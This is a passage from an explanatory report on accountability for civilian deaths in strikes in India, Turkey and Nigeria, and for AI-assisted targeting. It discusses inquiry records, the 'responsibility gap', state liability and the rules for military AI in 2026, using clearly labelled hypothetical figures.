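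Nagaland's separate petition is therefore the only remaining route to a trial. The state argues that the refusal to permit prosecution was arbitrary and against the public interest, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court directs central government to answer state petition*. It cites the informant's warning and the soldiers' failure to call out to the miners, which the law requires them to do in the local language, as Morung Express' *Oting Killings* (2025) reported. If the state wins, the court could grant permission itself or send the decision back to the ministry. The ministry might well refuse again. It told Parliament in 2018 that it had refused all 50 such requests from Jammu and Kashmir since 2001, according to Human Rights Watch's *Indian Troops Won’t Be Tried for Nagaland Killings*.

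A trial might not end in murder convictions, because the dispute is over whom the soldiers thought they were killing. Police investigators stressed that the soldiers shot with a clear intention to kill, but soldiers in an ambush nearly always intend to kill. The Indian Penal Code excused a person who acted on a mistake of fact in good faith, which it defined as requiring due care and attention. A court would have to decide whether a commander took due care when he ignored a tip that his own phone tracking had confirmed.

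The state approved 500,000 rupees for each family of the dead and 50,000 for each injured person, NDTV reported. Maktoob Media reported another 1.1 million rupees from the central government, for a total of about $21,000 per family at the time. The village council and the families refused compensation unless the soldiers were tried in a civilian court and the government repealed the Act across the north-east. By 2023 the families had received only a first instalment, and the head of the village students' union complained that nobody was helping the 13 or 14 injured, according to Mokokchung Times' *Nagaland Government, political parties’ apathy toward Oting victims continues* (2023).

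Morung Express' *Oting killings* (2026) confirmed on 3 December that the petition was still undecided. Two days later, the Konyak Union, which represents the victims' community, ended its fifth annual commemoration. Nagaland Post's *KU marks Oting Black Day, renews call for justice* (2026) reported that the union's general secretary said the lack of prosecution should not be taken to mean that no one was responsible. Morung Express' *On Oting fifth anniversary, Konyak Union renews demand for justice* (2026) reported that he also asked the government to reconsider its refusal.

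### Roboski, Turkey, 2011

On the night of 28 December 2011, Turkish F-16s bombed a group of villagers from Roboski, near the Iraqi border, as they brought smuggled goods home with pack animals. The attack killed 34 people, 18 of them children, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court refuses appeal by families of Uludere victims*. Drones had watched the group beforehand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that an American Predator spotted the group first, and that Turkish officers then sent it to look elsewhere.

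Officials said that the forces had mistaken the villagers for fighters of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which used the same mountains. Smuggling fuel and cigarettes was the main trade in the area, and villagers said that local soldiers knew the route and usually tolerated its use, though a column of people and animals crossing the border at night could also have been PKK fighters. Software is not known to have helped judge the images, and the strike took place more than five years before Project Maven began, so this case also belongs under "AI role absent".

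In 2013, a parliamentary subcommittee with a governing-party majority found no evidence that the killing was deliberate. Civilian prosecutors passed the file to the military prosecutor at the General Staff, who dropped the case in January 2014 on the ground that the officers had made an "inevitable" mistake while doing their duty. A mistake is inevitable only if no feasible check would have caught it. A call to the nearest army post to ask whether villagers were out on the route that night would have caught this one, unless the soldiers there really did not know.

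No higher court has ruled on that question. The families applied to Turkey's Constitutional Court in 2014, but it rejected their application in 2016 because documents were missing or late. The European Court of Human Rights declared their case inadmissible in 2018 because they had not properly used the remedies available in Turkey. The human rights lawyer Kerem Altıparmak says in JINHA's *Roboski Massacre* that the families' lawyers asked prosecutors in Diyarbakır to reopen the investigation and later applied to the Constitutional Court again. Procedural deadlines have a legitimate purpose, and the European court acts only after national courts have had their chance, but together these rules meant that a paperwork failure by the families' lawyers ended the scrutiny of 34 deaths.

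The government offered compensation of about 123,000 lira for each person killed, and the families refused it. Ten years after the bombing, no official had stood trial. On the thirteenth anniversary, in December 2024, twelve bar associations condemned both courts for rejecting the case on procedural grounds and called for those responsible to face justice, Turkish Minute reported. The Istanbul branch of Turkey's Human Rights Association told Bianet that there had been no effective investigation.

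### Tudun Biri, Nigeria, 2023

On 3 December 2023, people in Tudun Biri, a farming village in Kaduna State without electricity, brought in a generator and a floodlight to celebrate Maulud, the Prophet Muhammad's birth. Children from the surrounding hamlets gathered around the light. At 10 pm a missile from an army drone hit the middle of the crowd, and a second missile hit people who had run in to help. At least 85 villagers died and more than 70 were seriously injured, according to a HumAngle investigation published as the Pulitzer Center's *The Long Road to Justice for Survivors of AI-Enabled Drone Wars* (2026).

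The air force denied involvement, and the army accepted responsibility the next morning. It said that its crew, on patrol against the armed gangs Nigerians call bandits, had seen a group of people and wrongly judged their "pattern of activities" to be similar to the bandits'. Abubakar Musa, who commands the local volunteer guard, told HumAngle that the crew should have recognized its mistake from the light, because bandits hide in the dark. The first strike killed his wife, whom he had ransomed from one of these gangs eight months earlier, and their eight-year-old daughter.

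Five anonymous army officers instead told HumAngle that ground troops fighting bandits in the nearby forest had lost sight of them and called for air support, and that the drone crew received the wrong grid reference. Unnamed sources in the army's operations wing gave a third account, in which an automated system could not make out the human details of the gathering and its data led the operators to see a probable target. No named source has tied a machine's output to this strike, so it is labelled "AI role unknown".

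Different people would be to blame under each explanation. A wrong grid reference would be the fault of the ground troops or whoever passed it on. Misreading the crowd would be the crew's error, although a crew told that bandits were there would have been much more likely to see them. If software had marked the crowd as suspicious, an inquiry would also have to look at who supplied the system and who approved its use. The explanations could all be partly true.

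In May 2024 the military said it had completed an investigation and would court-martial two officers for negligence. Nobody has told the village whether the officers were tried or convicted, and the army did not answer HumAngle's questions about the trial.

The vice-president and the state governor visited and, according to villagers, promised each family diyya, the compensation that Islamic law requires for an accidental killing. No family had received any when HumAngle visited in April 2026. The government had built a road, a clinic, a school and a skills centre. The clinic had no patients that day, and its medical officer had received no salary since starting in 2024. The school, for more than 500 children, had closed because its volunteer teachers could not keep working unpaid. One survivor, Firdausi Hashiru, had lost teeth and the front of her tongue to shrapnel, and another girl's elbow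 had healed at a fixed right angle. More than forty orphans depended on their neighbours.

Nigerian law does not oblige the state to pay diyya. Hassan-Taiwo Adebayo of the Institute for Security Studies told HumAngle that families could sue, go to the national human rights commission or ask the military for a condolence payment, which needs no court, but warned that these options might not work in practice. In January 2023, an air force drone killed more than 40 herders in Rukubi as they unloaded cattle from trailers. The air force insisted for a year that it had acted on credible intelligence, then apologised and promised restitution. It has not compensated the survivors, although the government built a clinic. The man who kept the herders' records died in the blast with his ledger, so the community cannot be sure how many people were killed. It is not known whether AI played a role in the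 strike.

In all three countries, the defence establishment decided whether to prosecute: a ministry in India, the General Staff's prosecutor in Turkey and the military in Nigeria. Militaries have reasons for wanting this. Military prosecutors understand operations, and the Indian army argues that repealing its special powers would harm morale. Soldiers who expect murder charges for an honest error may also hesitate against a real attacker. But these reasons apply far less to planned ambushes and air strikes than to split-second decisions, and they do not explain why the findings stay secret.

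### Strikes that nobody can trace to a machine

An American strike killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq in February 2024. None of the three inquiries had to determine whether AI helped to choose the target, and the military says it has "no way of knowing".

The military admitted that it had killed a civilian, but the family received little. In a letter dated 29 January 2025, the Air Force's chief of staff expressed condolences but did not mention how al-Rawi died. His brother Anmar told Airwars that the United States had paid nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to the family's house.

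Recording whether AI contributed is technically easy. In 2025 the head of the NGA said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. The label shows analysts how a report was made. To help an inquiry, it would have to stay attached as the report leads to a target, a strike and a casualty file. The same official said that Maven could now make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which is too fast for anyone to write notes, so the tracking would have to be designed in advance.

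An inquiry into an AI-assisted strike would need several kinds of record:

| Record | What investigators could do with it |
|---|---|
| A number linking the alert to the strike | Establish whether AI contributed at all |
| Model version | Run the same software again, since a later version may give a different answer |
| The image or data the software received | See whether the error began with the sensor, the location or the model |
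| Score | See how strongly the software favoured its answer |
| Threshold, and who last changed it | Find out whether headquarters had accepted more false alerts |
| The image and text shown to the reviewer | Judge what a careful person could have noticed |
| Start and end time of the review | Tell a real check from a rubber stamp |

Investigators can easily overlook which version of the model was in use at the time of a strike. Companies have retrained Maven's algorithms overnight, so investigators who tested the current software a year later could be testing a different program. Rerunning the right version would show that the software makes the error, but not why. Human Rights Watch lists other obstacles to understanding a system's output, including secrecy about the data behind it, trade secrets and military classification.

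These records would help most in a case like Tudun Biri. The coordinates sent to the crew would show whether they received the wrong grid reference, and a log of any automated markings on the screen would show whether software had drawn attention to the crowd. The records would help less in a case like Oting, where the police had phone data, time-stamped messages and a recording of the shooting, but the case closed because the ministry refused permission to use them in court.

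### The responsibility gap

Even if the records showed that a machine had made the mistake, investigators might find no one to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends on patterns it has found in data, so its makers and users cannot fully foresee what it will do.

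In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths. He considered blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine, and found a problem with each. The programmer may have warned the army of the system's limits, the commander cannot control which target the weapon picks, and punishing a machine makes no sense. With most of the systems used in counterinsurgency, a person still approves each attack, so Sparrow's argument applies only when that person has no realistic way to tell a correct alert from a false one.

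The phone software in the invented district raises this problem. Of its 1,178 alerts, 180 were correct, a precision of 15%. Suppose the army attacks people because of the alert alone and kills a farmer who waters his fields at night. Nobody foresaw that the software would flag him, but anyone who knew its error rates and the approximate number of fighters could have foreseen that about 85 of every 100 people attacked would be civilians. Similarly, a man who fires into a crowd is not excused because he doesn't know whom he will hit. The first reply to the gap argument is therefore that a commander is responsible for using a system with a known error rate, even if he didn't foresee each particular error.

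The commander's share of the blame depends on what he knew. If the vendor truthfully told him only that the software was 99% accurate, he may have thought that nearly every alert was correct. Some of the blame then shifts to whoever bought the software without asking what share of its alerts were correct. The commander is still partly to blame, because the law of armed conflict required him to do everything feasible to verify his target, and he could have asked the same question.

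Criminal liability is harder to establish. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, and a commander who believes his target is a fighter does not have that intention. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough in the case of General Stanislav Galić in 2003. A commander who knows that 85% of alerts are wrong and attacks on an alert alone is surely reckless, but it is less certain that the International Criminal Court would convict him. A military court can punish negligence, which was the accusation in Nigeria.

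The gap argument is most convincing when conditions change after honest testing. Suppose that tests in winter showed a precision of 90%, with 20 false alerts for every 180 correct ones, and that harvest work then raised the false alerts to 998 for the same 180 correct ones. For the first few attacks, the commander would reasonably believe that nine in ten alerts were right when the true figure was 15%. He could fairly be excused for those attacks, although the people who planned the tests should have thought of the harvest. The excuse would not last long, because if he investigated the first ten alerts, he would expect about nine to be correct but would probably find only one or two. An army can remain unaware of the change for years only by not investigating, and whoever made that choice is responsible for the deaths that follow.

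The reviewer is the easiest person to blame and often the least able to prevent the error. At the 20 seconds per name reported for Lavender, one reviewer could get through all 1,178 alerts in about six and a half hours. To avoid approving an attack on a civilian, he would have to reject all 998 alerts that flagged civilians. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because he absorbs the blame for a system he barely controls, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A court-martial that punished only him would leave the alert threshold and the time limit unchanged.

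Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), doubt that someone must be to blame for every death. Engineers design bridges with a tolerated risk of failure, and a death within that tolerance may be nobody's fault. They argue that weapons should be judged by whether they spread risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate weapon design accordingly. No plausible regulator would tolerate a precision of 15% for attacks. Their view is attractive for a much better system, but in a counterinsurgency the farmers carry nearly all of the risk, while the force that benefits from the software decides how much risk to tolerate.

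### When the state has to answer

A state is responsible for an unlawful attack whether or not any individual is. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, whatever a soldier does in his official role counts as an act of the state, even if he disobeys orders. A victim's family would need to show only that the attack broke an international rule, without finding a guilty officer or explaining how the software works.

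Under the law of armed conflict, an attack on a civilian after an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, so a family's claim can fail. This is why the Air Force's inspector general could find no violation in the Kabul strike that killed ten civilians. If only 15% of a system's alerts were correct, the state could hardly argue that a strike based on an alert alone was reasonable. If a second source had raised that share to 98%, as an independent check did in the hypothetical valley, the state could make the argument with some force, and the families of the 2% targeted by mistake might have no claim. Human rights law is more favourable to families. The European Court of Human Rights found Britain responsible for the deaths in Gibraltar even though the soldiers had honestly believed that they faced a bomb.

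Families also need a court that will hear their claims, but India's section 6 blocks lawsuits as well as prosecutions. German judges reached a similar result in a case from Afghanistan that did not involve AI. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, believing the people around them were insurgents. Many were villagers who had come to collect fuel, and the strike killed dozens of civilians. Germany paid families $5,000 each without accepting liability, but in 2016 its Federal Court of Justice ruled that state liability law does not cover military operations abroad. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated the strike adequately.

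Compensation alone may also be a weak deterrent. If an army killed all 998 wrongly flagged civilians in the invented district and the state paid each family what India offered in Oting, the total would be about $21 million. Many governments could pay that and continue as before, which is a reason to hold commanders personally responsible as well.

### The rules in late 2026

No treaty regulates the software that helps soldiers decide whom to attack. In June 2026 states discussed military AI in Geneva, as UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 had called for, but these informal exchanges cannot adopt binding rules. Earlier meetings produced voluntary statements, including a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and the outcome documents of a series of summits. Human Rights Watch complains in its briefing for the Geneva talks that the abstract language of "responsibility" in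 these statements may obscure duties that states already have. It asks for systems whose outputs investigators can trace, public information on AI's part in the use of force, and accessible ways for victims to obtain redress.

Separate UN talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A ban on those weapons would not cover most of the systems used in counterinsurgency, because a person approves the attack. An army could comply with the ban even if a reviewer approved an alert every 20 seconds.

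Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. But the Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, whether by public bodies or private companies. An intelligence service could therefore score residents with software that the police could not lawfully use. If the police later used the same software in ordinary policing, the Act would apply. The exemption matters mostly within Europe, since the Act would not govern a Nigerian drone strike even without it.

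The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets states exclude activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these still respect international law, including human rights. Victims in those cases must therefore rely on the general law that already applied to Roboski, and the convention gives them no new right to learn whether an algorithm was involved.

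Relatives have also tried to sue governments for helping another country carry out strikes. Noor Khan, whose father died at the Datta Khel jirga in Pakistan, asked English courts to consider whether British officials who passed location intelligence to the CIA could be guilty of a crime. The Court of Appeal refused in 2014, largely because answering would have meant judging US conduct.

In July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by two Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike in 2012. It is unknown whether AI played a role in the strike. The complainants argued that Germany should do more to ensure that the United States used its base at Ramstein lawfully, because data for drone flights passes through a relay station there. The court held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state's attacks, but only if there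 is a sufficient connection to German authority and a serious danger that the other state is systematically breaking international law. The complaint failed on the second condition, because the judges did not find that the United States was using unacceptable standards to tell fighters from civilians.

Future claimants would need evidence of a pattern, most directly the number of people a force had targeted, the number it had misidentified and the precision of the alerts it acted on. The force accused of breaking the law holds those figures, and a German court cannot order the United States to hand them over.
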